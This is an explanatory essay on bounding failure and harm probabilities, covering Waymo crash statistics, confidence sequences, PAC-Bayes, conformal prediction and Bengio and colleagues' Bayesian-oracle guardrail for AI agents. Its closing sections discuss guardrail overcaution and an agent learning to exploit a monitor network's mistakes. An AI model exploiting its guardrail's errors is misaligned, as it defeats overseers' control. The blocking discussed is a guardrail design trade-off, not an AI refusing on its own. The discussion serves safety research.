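However, the record includes at least one death if it covers every fatal crash involving a Waymo vehicle. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove away. The news report covers only those 12 months, so it does not establish the total number of deaths since driverless service began.

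Whether this death counts changes the answer completely. The table shows what 271.3 million miles would support for each count.

| Deaths counted | Exact frequentist 95% limit, per mile | Conservative confidence in human-level safety, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002% |

Excluding the death because Waymo's vehicle did not cause it would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, since the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The 0.002% comes from a prior that puts the entire 90% on a nearly perfect vehicle, so it is not a sensible estimate of anyone's actual confidence. If the 90% sat at the engineering goal instead, the confidence after one death would be 63%. Leaving the distribution of x below ε unspecified therefore greatly reduces the confidence one can claim after a fatality.

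The human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it covers driving across the whole country in 2013, while Waymo's published comparison covers urban streets in five areas and excludes freeways. Waymo advises against comparing its vehicles with the national average, because crash rates vary from place to place, and it adjusts its own benchmarks to the areas where its vehicles drive. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and according to Clubic it hasn't yet driven enough miles to do so.

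For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the data are strong enough without a prior. Clubic reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.8, so the rate is at most about 13% of the benchmark, provided the benchmark is accurate and the crashes are independent. Applying this limit to deaths would require assuming that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal for autonomous vehicles and human drivers.

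Independent research gives these figures some support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, though, it found a total crash rate 4% higher. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from the institute's president, David Harkey, that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

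### Which vehicle drove those miles?

The 271.3 million miles go back to 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, and no single version of the software drove them all. Every formula in this section assumes a constant fatality rate, but a software update or a move to a new city can change the rate. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, an unmodified version would take over 16 months to reach 275 million miles and about four months to reach 69 million.

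Zhao and colleagues give one reason to treat the rate as constant anyway. If a separate safety subsystem prevents most accidents, it may determine the vehicle's overall safety even while the learned parts change. They call this only a first approximation, because updating the learned parts changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

Their 2020 paper gives a way to count miles driven by an old version as evidence for a new one. The assessor states her confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again finds the least favourable prior. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and θ = 0.9. If φ is 1, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If φ is 0.99, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million.

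The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles a new vehicle assessed from scratch would need, because that assessment would give the new version its own 90% confidence of meeting the goal. Here the new version is supported only by a comparison with the old one, and the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that this comparison is wrong. An update therefore needs little extra driving if the developer can show that it almost certainly does no harm. Otherwise, most of the old mileage is of little use.

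Developers might prefer to point to a trend of improvement. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver took over during testing. After correcting for the models' past errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for certifying safety. The number of disengagements depends partly on how alert and trusting the drivers are, and the average can improve even if some updates make the vehicle worse. If the latest update made the vehicle much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

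## Correcting Bayesian bounds so that they hold even if the prior is wrong

The worst-case priors in the road-test calculations protect against beliefs the assessor has not stated, but not against a stated belief that is too optimistic. Other methods start from a complete prior or a fitted Bayesian model and correct the bound so that it holds even if the prior is wrong.

Any such correction loosens the bound. The tester with the Beta(1, 700) prior got a limit of 0.0030 after 300 clean runs. But a robot that fails on 0.9% of runs has a 6.6% chance of producing that record, so a method with 95% coverage must give a limit of at least 0.009 in that case. The same argument works for every failure rate up to 0.0099, the exact frequentist limit, so no valid method can give a lower limit after 300 clean runs unless it adds randomness, as Vincent and colleagues do.

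### The prior-to-posterior ratio

One correction changes only how the tester reads her posterior. Instead of cutting off its upper 5%, she keeps every failure rate whose prior density is less than 20 times its posterior density. In general, she keeps every θ for which

$$R_t(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D_t)}<\frac1\delta ,$$

where D_t is the data from the first t runs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ, these sets contain the true value at every t. The bound is therefore time-uniform, and she can check the results after each run and stop whenever she likes. She has to choose the prior before seeing the data, and it has to give some weight to every possible value, but it doesn't have to be right.

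The proof begins by using Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as an average over the prior:

$$R_t(\theta)=\int \frac{p(D_t\mid\eta)}{p(D_t\mid\theta)}\,p(\eta)\,d\eta .$$

Now let θ be the true value. Each new result x multiplies the fraction for a given η by p(x | η)/p(x | θ). Since x really does occur with probability p(x | θ), the expected value of this factor is

$$\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,\frac{p(x\mid\eta)}{p(x\mid\theta)}=\sum_x p(x\mid\eta)=1 .$$

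So whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the ratio after the next run equals its current value. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. The ratio starts at 1 and never goes below zero, like the money of a gambler who enters a fair game with one dollar and cannot borrow.

The probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (*Ville's inequality*). To see why, suppose the gambler quits as soon as she has 20 dollars. Quitting doesn't make a fair game unfair, so she still has one dollar on average at any later time. If she reached 20 dollars more than one time in 20, her average would be above one dollar. The true value can drop out of the tester's set only if the ratio at that value reaches 20, so the chance that it ever drops out is at most 5%.

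For a Beta(1, b) prior and n clean runs, the ratio is b/(b + n) divided by (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is

$$p = 1-\Big(\frac{\delta\, b}{b+n}\Big)^{1/n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, this gives a bound of 0.0111 with the Beta(1, 700) prior and 0.0286 with a uniform prior. The table also covers cases where some runs fail. The exact limit assumes the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.

| Failures in 300 runs | Exact frequentist limit | Credible bound, Beta(1, 700) | Ratio bound, Beta(1, 700) | Ratio bound, uniform prior |
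|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0030 | 0.0111 | 0.0286 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 15 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.108 |

With 15 failures, the observed failure rate is 0.05, and the credible bound is less than half that rate because the prior is so optimistic. The ratio bound with the same prior is 0.167, which is above the observed rate. A bad prior makes the ratio bound loose, but the bound still has 95% coverage.

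The ratio bound is wider than the exact limit mostly because it remains valid however often the tester checks the results. Suppose a robot fails on slightly more than 1% of runs. A tester who applies the exact method once, after 299 runs, has a 5% chance of wrongly certifying "at most 1%". If one run has failed, she may continue to 473 runs, where one failure in total also gives a limit of 1%. Allowing this extension raises her total risk of wrongly certifying the robot to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. With the ratio bound, the total risk stays below 5% no matter how many times she checks.

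Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method mainly for sampling from a finite batch. In their example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws they could conclude with 95% confidence that most were green. A factory could inspect a batch of robots in the same way, and its limit on the number of faulty robots would shrink to the true number once it had inspected them all. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior to anyone who has no idea of the truth, though they add that a riskier choice does relatively little harm.

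The likelihood still has to be correct. If a bad setup makes a whole session of runs fail together, the factors in the proof no longer average to 1, and the ratio bound is as unreliable as the exact bound.

### The same ratio for an unknown function

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, apply the ratio to whole functions. They keep every function f for which

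$$\mathbb E_{g\sim \text{prior}}\left[\frac{p(D_t\mid g)}{p(D_t\mid f)}\right]<\frac1\delta ,$$

and the band at a setting x runs from the lowest to the highest value that these functions take there. The band holds for all settings and all times at once, and the search may choose its next test in any way it likes based on past results. The kernel and length scale can be wrong.

In one simulation, a function was drawn from one Gaussian process and modelled with another that had the wrong parameters. After three measurements, the ordinary posterior band was narrow and mostly missed the function, and after 60 it still did not contain the function. The corrected band was very wide at first and narrowed as the measurements accumulated.

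In the earlier drone example, with 20 flights at five unrelated settings, the Bayesian band extended 0.30 on each side of the prediction at a tested setting, and the best frequentist band extended 0.81. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio band extends about 0.31 when the drone's performance is close to the prior mean of zero at all five settings, and about 0.4 when its performance is 2 at all five. The ratio band is narrower than the frequentist band here because it widens only as far as the measured values disagree with the prior, while the frequentist band allows for the worst function within the norm limit.

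This comparison covers only the tested settings. Between them, f could take any value, so the engineer has to restrict it to some class of functions, for example by limiting its RKHS norm or its slope. If she uses the norm, she again has to find an upper limit for it. The method also assumes normally distributed noise with known variance. Neiswanger and Ramdas write that inference is essentially impossible if both the prior and the noise model can be arbitrarily wrong, although they report that giving each measurement less weight in the likelihood makes the band more robust.

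### PAC-Bayes control

The ratio bound applies to a policy already chosen. In *PAC-Bayes control*, the prior is over policies instead, and the certificate covers a policy learned from the same data used to certify it. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues developed this approach for robots that must work in new environments. They applied it to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and to a small drone flying among obstacles.

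The designer first chooses a probability distribution P over policies, for example over the weights of a neural network. She then collects N training environments and uses them to find a better distribution Q. This "posterior" doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, and she can use any training method. When the robot enters a new environment, it draws a policy from Q. Let Ĉ be the average failure rate of these policies in the training environments and C their failure rate in new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments, every Q satisfies

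$$C \le \hat C+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it measures how far training has moved the distribution. If all of Q's weight is on a single policy that had probability w under P, the divergence is ln(1/w).

The proof resembles the one for the ratio bound:

1. Take one policy, fixed in advance, and let d measure the mismatch between its observed and true failure rates. (The measure is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two coins with those probabilities of heads.) Over repeated training sets, the average of e^(Nd) is at most 2√N.
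2. Averaging over policies drawn from P does not change this. By Markov's inequality, which is Ville's inequality for a single moment, the average over P exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Whichever Q the designer picks, the average of Nd under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^(Nd) under P. Step 2 limits that logarithm to ln(2√N/δ), so the average of d under Q is at most (KL + ln(2√N/δ))/N.

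A standard inequality then turns the limit on d into the square root in the formula. Instead, solving for C directly from the limit on d gives a tighter bound when failures are rare.

Suppose there are 1,000 training environments, the policies fail in 2% of them, and δ is 0.05.

| Divergence from the prior | Square-root bound on C | Direct bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 18.9% | 10.7% |

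A divergence of 50 is easy to reach with a neural network. If the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, shifting 10,000 weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each is enough. A bad prior loosens the certificate because training has to move further from it to find a good policy, but the certificate remains valid.

The designer could also train on 500 environments and test the finished policy on the other 500. If it failed in 2% of those as well, the exact limit would be about 3.4%, lower than either bound in the table. PAC-Bayes can be the better choice if environments are so scarce that training on half of them would produce a poor policy. Its bound also holds for every Q at once, so she can compare several training runs and keep the one with the lowest bound.

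The training environments and the new ones must be independent draws from the same distribution. C is also an average over environments and over policies drawn from Q, so a robot with a certified failure rate of 5% could still fail every time in one building out of 20.

### Resizing a band by its past errors

*Conformal prediction* does not require either the prior or the likelihood to be correct. It measures the errors of any model's predictions on data that the model has not seen, and uses them to set the width of its intervals. If 19 past errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the next one is the largest with probability 1/20. An interval that extends on either side of the prediction by the largest of the 19 past errors therefore contains the next outcome at least 95% of the time.

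To correct a Gaussian process band, an engineer can divide each error by the standard deviation the model predicted for it. With 99 such scores, she uses the 95th smallest as her multiplier. If it is 3.4, the band extends 3.4 standard deviations on each side instead of the usual 1.96. Deliu and Liseo describe versions that score outcomes using the model's full predictive distribution, an idea they trace to Larry Wasserman more than a decade ago. The coverage holds for any prior and model, but a good Bayesian model makes the intervals narrower.

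The guarantee covers the next measurement, not the true function or the failure rate. It averages over both the calibration data and the new case, so it does not apply to any particular setting. The exchangeability assumption fails once a search starts choosing its tests, because the settings it will try next differ systematically from those it has already tried.

### A budget of unsafe tests

*Online conformal prediction* avoids exchangeability by correcting itself as it goes. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, combine it with SafeOpt, the search that tests only settings its band certifies as safe. Their version accepts a proportion α of unsafe tests and adjusts the multiplier β to stay within it. After each test it updates a tally,

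$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-a),$$

where err is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size and a is slightly below α. The tally sets β. At or below 0, β is zero and the search relies on the mean prediction with no margin. Between 0 and 1, β grows, and from 1 upwards it is infinite, which leaves only the settings that the engineer already knew to be safe. Unsafe tests then stop until the tally has fallen below 1 again, and this keeps the total within the budget for any safety function.

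Suppose the engineer plans 100 flights, allows 10% of them to be unsafe, and starts the tally at 0 with η = 2. Each unsafe flight adds 1.83 to the tally, and each safe one subtracts 0.17. If the first flight is unsafe, the search returns to the known safe settings for five flights, then resumes with β at about 2.2. After six more safe flights, it again proceeds with no added caution.

In effect, the method uses up its budget of unsafe tests. That may be acceptable in one application Zhang and colleagues tested, where "unsafe" means a film that a viewer rates below four stars, but few drone owners would agree to ten crashes. The engineer also cannot set the budget below one crash. The paper states the guarantee for any α above zero, but the proof needs a to be non-negative, which requires a budget of more than one unsafe test.

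If the safety measurements are noisy, an unsafe setting may look safe. The version of the method for noisy measurements therefore counts a test as unsafe unless the measurement clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 tests and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations if the noise is normal. The budget then holds with probability 90%, provided the engineer has a valid limit on how often large noise values occur.

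In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave both SafeOpt and their conformal version of it a length scale three times too long. Over 50 tests without noise, the conformal version stayed within its budget of 30% unsafe tests throughout. SafeOpt aims for no unsafe tests, but its rate was above 30% for a considerable part of the search. The conformal version also found a better setting, which reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the right length scale and a large enough norm limit, however, SafeOpt made no unsafe tests, which the conformal version does not aim to achieve.

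In another test, on a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SafeOpt met the safety target only when the noise was large. More noise widened SafeOpt's band, which made the search more conservative.

### Calibrated on average over the settings

Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, consider a simpler task, in which the measured settings are random draws and the measurements are exact. They define calibration as the fraction of all settings at which the interval contains the true value, weighted by how likely each setting is to be drawn. One reason they give for this definition is that it can be tested. A set of fresh test points can show that 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, whereas a single value f(x) can never contradict the model's prediction at x, because a normal distribution allows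 any value.

They propose two corrections. Both leave out each measurement in turn, predict it from the others, and divide the error by the predicted standard deviation to get a score. The conformal correction uses these scores directly and has the usual guarantee, but its predictive distribution has steps, so many search algorithms cannot use it. The Bayesian correction fits a smooth curve to the scores. The curve can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a cautious user can set its spread to a high percentile of the posterior. In an example with 150 measurements, the usual maximum-likelihood fit predicted the function accurately but gave poorly calibrated intervals. Both corrections improved the calibration without making the predictions less accurate.

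Pion and Vazquez also review proofs that more data may not help. Hadji and Szabó showed in 2021 that if the user fits the length scale of a squared exponential kernel by maximum likelihood, the coverage of the credible sets can fall to zero for a large class of functions. This agrees with Capone and colleagues' results on the robot arm data.

A band that is calibrated over all settings can still be wrong at the settings that matter for safety. If 3% of a drone's settings would crash it, a band could be wrong at all of those and correct at the other 97%.

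### World models that are wrong with confidence

Robots that learn from camera images often use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next using a compressed internal representation. A safety filter can let the robot act only if the predicted next state looks safe, and otherwise hand control to a backup policy. Many filters estimate the model's uncertainty from how much the predictions of several networks differ, which misses any mistake the networks share.

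Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the new camera image, and records the distance between them.
2. It sets a radius from the recorded distances by online conformal prediction. If the latest error was larger than the radius, the method aims for a higher percentile next time, and otherwise for a slightly lower one.
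3. It searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the state with the lowest estimated safety. If even this one is acceptable, the robot carries on, and if not, the backup policy takes over.

The filter starts with the largest radius it allows, which comes from earlier calibration runs, and shrinks the radius if its predictions prove accurate.

To test it, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tested let the car hit an obstacle. In the slippery area, the networks' predictions were wrong, but their disagreement stayed low. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, so the new filter expanded its radius and steered away in time. They also report significantly fewer failures than existing filters in further simulations and on hardware.

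Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot crashes. If the designer aims for 10%, allows another 5% for the calibration of the largest radius, and uses a step size of 0.05, the limit for a run of 200 steps is 24.5%. Almost ten percentage points of this arise because the run is short, and they would shrink in a longer one. The robot could crash on one of the steps where the error exceeds the radius. The theorem also does not cover errors in the safety estimate in step 3, which comes from a neural network trained inside the same world model.

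The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This assumption fails if the car reaches slippery ground and the filter was never calibrated on it. The filter can still react, as it did in the test, but the largest radius may be too small.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

An engineer can also try to learn a better prior from earlier tasks, instead of correcting a poor one afterwards. A company that has tuned 50 similar drones knows something about how quickly performance changes with the settings. *Meta-learning* fits a prior to data from such tasks, so that a new task needs only a few measurements. Jonas Rothfuss and colleagues applied this to safe Bayesian optimization in 2022. They chose among priors by checking how well calibrated each one was on the earlier tasks, and reported faster searches without a loss of safety on test functions and a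 high-precision motion system. Zhang and colleagues point out that the approach has no formal safety guarantee.

*Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (Yuan and Doan, 2024) proposes Trust-Bayes, a method that searches for the prior that best explains the earlier tasks, but only among calibrated priors, meaning those whose bands contain the truth often enough. The bands must meet this condition both before and after the model is updated with data from the task, because a robot starting to explore has only its prior to rely on.

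The experiment used 2,000 functions, each made by adding slow or fast waves to a trend. A standard Gaussian process describes such functions badly. The bands were supposed to contain 90% of the true values. The table shows the results on 10,000 new functions.

| Method | Coverage before any data | Coverage after 20 measurements | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Bayes | 99.6% | 99.9% | 91 |
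| Same training without the coverage condition | 63.0% | 70.8% | 125 |

Ordinary meta-learning was overconfident even though the new functions came from the same source as the training functions. Trust-Bayes well exceeded its coverage target, with much wider bands. Part of the excess coverage comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Trust-Bayes uses to allow for the limited number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks and 100 check points in each, a prior has to reach about 95% coverage in training to qualify for a 90% target.

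The formula requires at least about 440 earlier tasks for a 90% target, even if every band is correct, and about 60,000 for a 99% target. A company with 50 drones has far too few. The formula also assumes that the prior was chosen in advance, but training uses the same data to choose the prior and to check it. The results on new functions suggest that this did little harm here, where the prior had only three adjustable numbers. A prior with a large neural network would need a check on separate tasks.

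Like the coverage of an ordinary credible bound, this guarantee is an average over tasks and inputs, but the average is taken over the population that produced the earlier tasks instead of over a chosen prior. It therefore suits a factory with good records and a steady product, but offers little protection for a drone with a new type of motor. Yuan and Doan tested only simulated regression, so their results show how well the bands fit, not how safely a robot would behave.

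*Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned prior to control a robot. The controller relies on a *control barrier function*, which measures the distance to danger and limits how fast the robot may approach it. Some of the robot's dynamics are unknown, so the controller uses a Bayesian model to estimate their effect on this distance and plans for a pessimistic value. A neural network trained on earlier tasks supplies the model's features, and the same training supplies the prior over their weights.

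In one illustration, Wang and colleagues fitted two models to the same 10 or 20 measurements from a single safe path. A Gaussian process with an uninformative prior labelled much of the safe area unsafe, while the model with the learned prior mislabelled much less of it. They also report that their controller performed better in simulated obstacle courses than robust or Gaussian process versions of it. They assume in their safety analysis that some weighting of the learned features describes the new task up to random noise. If a new environment contains an effect absent from all the earlier ones, such as a strong crosswind, the features may be unable to represent it, and the pessimistic value may not be pessimistic enough.

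For a plain failure rate, the tester can avoid depending on the tasks being similar by putting the learned prior into the prior-to-posterior ratio. Suppose records from earlier robots suggest the Beta(1, 700) prior. She then needs 338 clean runs to certify a failure rate of at most 1%, compared with 984 with a uniform prior, and in both cases she may check after every run. If the new robot is unlike the earlier ones and fails more often than the prior implies, she will need many more runs to certify anything, but her risk of issuing a false certificate stays below 5%.

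## Bounding the probability of harm across competing theories of the world

The mathematics behind the prior-to-posterior ratio applies to entire theories of how the world behaves as well as to failure rates. This matters for an AI system that has to act in untested situations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a posterior over many such theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every possible action. Before the system acts, a *guardrail* rejects the proposed action if any theory that is still plausible puts the probability of harm above a set limit.

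### Why the average can mislead

Suppose a delivery robot is considering a shortcut across a frozen pond. It started with equal priors on three theories about the ice, and its sensor readings have led to the posteriors below.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of falling through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Patchy ice | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Thin ice | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

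The usual Bayesian prediction is the average over the posterior, which is the sum of the products, 0.77%. If the limit is 1%, a guardrail that used this average would let the robot cross, even though the risk is 2% if the ice is patchy and 50% if it is thin.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates amounts to a vote, and the vote goes wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate of the probability of harm is safe to use no matter which member is right.

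The average is still correct in the sense that, over many ponds with these posteriors, 0.77% of crossings would end in the water. But this robot faces only one pond, much as the company that installed the same controller in its whole fleet relies on only one controller design.

If the guardrail used the maximum probability of harm over every conceivable theory, it would block every action, because some far-fetched theory always predicts disaster. It therefore has to exclude implausible theories, and the paper gives one rule for doing so with independent data and another for dependent data.

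### Independent data: a bound that is eventually right

With independent data, the guardrail selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the pond example, this is the thin-ice theory, so the bound is 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the bound is never below the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory still has a higher product of posterior and probability of harm, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does, so the bound is above the true probability.

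The theorem gives no value for N, and until N is reached the bound can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and puts the risk at 0.9, while a false one has a posterior of 0.90 and puts it at 0.1. The false theory has the higher product of posterior and risk, 0.09 against 0.045, so its risk of 0.1 becomes the bound. Such errors last longer when the theories make similar predictions about the data. If a robot fails on 1% of runs and a rival theory predicts 2%, shifting the odds by a factor of 100 towards the truth typically takes about 1,500 runs.

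### Dependent data: a bound that holds at all times

An agent that chooses its actions in the light of earlier results does not produce independent data. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their posteriors and count theory i as plausible if

$$P(i\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{j\,\text{ranked at or above}\,i}P(j\mid D),$$

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. Write i* for the true theory, D_t for the data up to time t, and x for the situation and proposed action. If α is less than δP(i*), then

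$$\Pr_{D\sim i^*}\Big[P(\text{harm}\mid x,i^*,D_t)\le\max_{i\ \text{plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,i,D_t)\ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } x\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

This guarantee is frequentist, although the rule uses only a posterior, because the true theory is fixed and the data vary, as in the definition of a confidence bound. In the proof, the inverse of the posterior of the true theory i* never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, that posterior then stays at or above δ times its prior forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum in the rule cannot exceed 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α passes, and the true theory remains among the plausible ones.

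The prior therefore has to give the true theory a weight above α/δ, but it doesn't have to match any real frequency. This requirement is hard to meet when there are many theories, because prior weights add up to 1 and so fewer than δ/α theories can have enough weight. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.001, the guarantee covers fewer than 50 theories. Covering a million equally weighted theories with the same δ requires α to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

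In the pond example, the thin-ice theory has a posterior of 0.01 and ranks last, so it counts as plausible only if α is at most 0.01. Each prior is one third, so the guarantee requires α to be below δ/3. The table sets α just under that limit.

| Confidence | Cut-off α | Plausible theories | Cautious bound | Ordinary credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.016 | thick, patchy | 0.02 | 0.02 |
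| 99% | 0.0033 | thick, patchy, thin | 0.5 | 0.02 |

At 99% confidence, the Bayesian and frequentist bounds differ by a factor of 25. The Bayesian bound can exclude the thin-ice theory because its posterior is only 1%. The frequentist bound depends instead on how far the evidence has lowered the theory's weight. That weight has fallen to 3% of its prior, and if the ice really were thin, the chance of the weight ever falling that far would be at most 3%. The frequentist bound can therefore exclude the theory at 95% confidence but not at 99%.

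The paper also has a cruder bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product in the first table divided by δP(i*), which is 0.3 at 95% confidence and a useless 1.5 at 99%.

The operator does not know which theory is true, so she has to assume a minimum prior weight for the true one. The prior-to-posterior ratio does not require this assumption, but it can leave her with infinitely many theories to check, while the paper's rule always leaves a finite number.

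### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal priors on all of them. It favours arms with a high expected reward.

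If the reward from one pull exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this threshold to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Without an explosion, an episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

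The experiment used 10,000 episodes and several values of the limit C on the estimated probability of an explosion. One guardrail used the true theory, which a guardrail would not normally know.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Near zero for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
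| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |
| Rule for dependent data, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Rule for dependent data, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Rule for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |

Many agents died at C = 0.1 even with the cheating guardrail because the limit applies to each step separately, as it does for the action filter on the slippery bridge. An agent that makes 25 pulls, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

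The cautious maximum did not clearly beat the average. At intermediate values of α, it sometimes led to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. But the game favoured the average, because the hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The maximum is meant to protect against an inaccurate prior, and the game did not test that case.

A second test measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees this at least 95% of the time only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. For larger α, the bound was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low.

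### Objections and replies

If the true theory is missing from the list, neither theorem applies. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* includes an example with a fair coin and two theories, say that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior never settles. After 10,000 tosses, a fair coin will often have produced 100 more heads than tails, which puts the odds in favour of the 60% theory at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. Later the odds will swing just as far the other way. A maximum over these two wrong theories is not a reliable bound for the real coin.

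*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an AI safety forum, argues that this condition is as hard to check as safety itself. Confirming that the list contains a theory that is right about every relevant danger would require the kind of knowledge of the world that the guarantee was supposed to replace. The critique also objects to the requirement that the theories be countable. A failure rate that can take any value between 0 and 1 violates this requirement, because no single value has a prior above zero. This problem is easier to solve, since the prior-to-posterior ratio works with probability densities.

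A broader prior makes it less likely that the true theory is missing. In his blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio states that the results assume a sufficiently broad prior, but he doesn't say how to check that it is broad enough. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), whose guarantee also depends on the prior weight of the true environment, argues for a prior that considers all conceivable environments. An agent with such a prior has a reason to be cautious, because it can never rule out that something unprecedented will bring it the lowest possible reward from then on.

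A broad prior can also make the guardrail block nearly everything. Suppose a theory agrees with the best one about everything observed so far but predicts that the next action will be a disaster, and this extra claim makes its prior a million times smaller. Existing data can't change the ratio between the two theories, because both fit it equally well. The disaster theory therefore stays plausible, and the guardrail blocks the action, whenever α is below about one in a million. Covering a million theories already requires a smaller α. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest letting the agent watch a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Once the mentor has taken the action safely, the disaster theory loses its weight.

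Computing the posterior is another obstacle. In a forum post sharing *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a co-author acknowledged that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. Bengio argues that the approximation would improve with more computing power, so a more powerful system could also be safer.

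But the cautious bound is sensitive to small errors in the approximation. In the pond example, at 99% confidence, estimating the posterior for thin ice as 0.003 instead of 0.01 would lower the bound from 0.5 to 0.02. Bengio and colleagues say approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also ask how to prevent the agent proposing actions from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.

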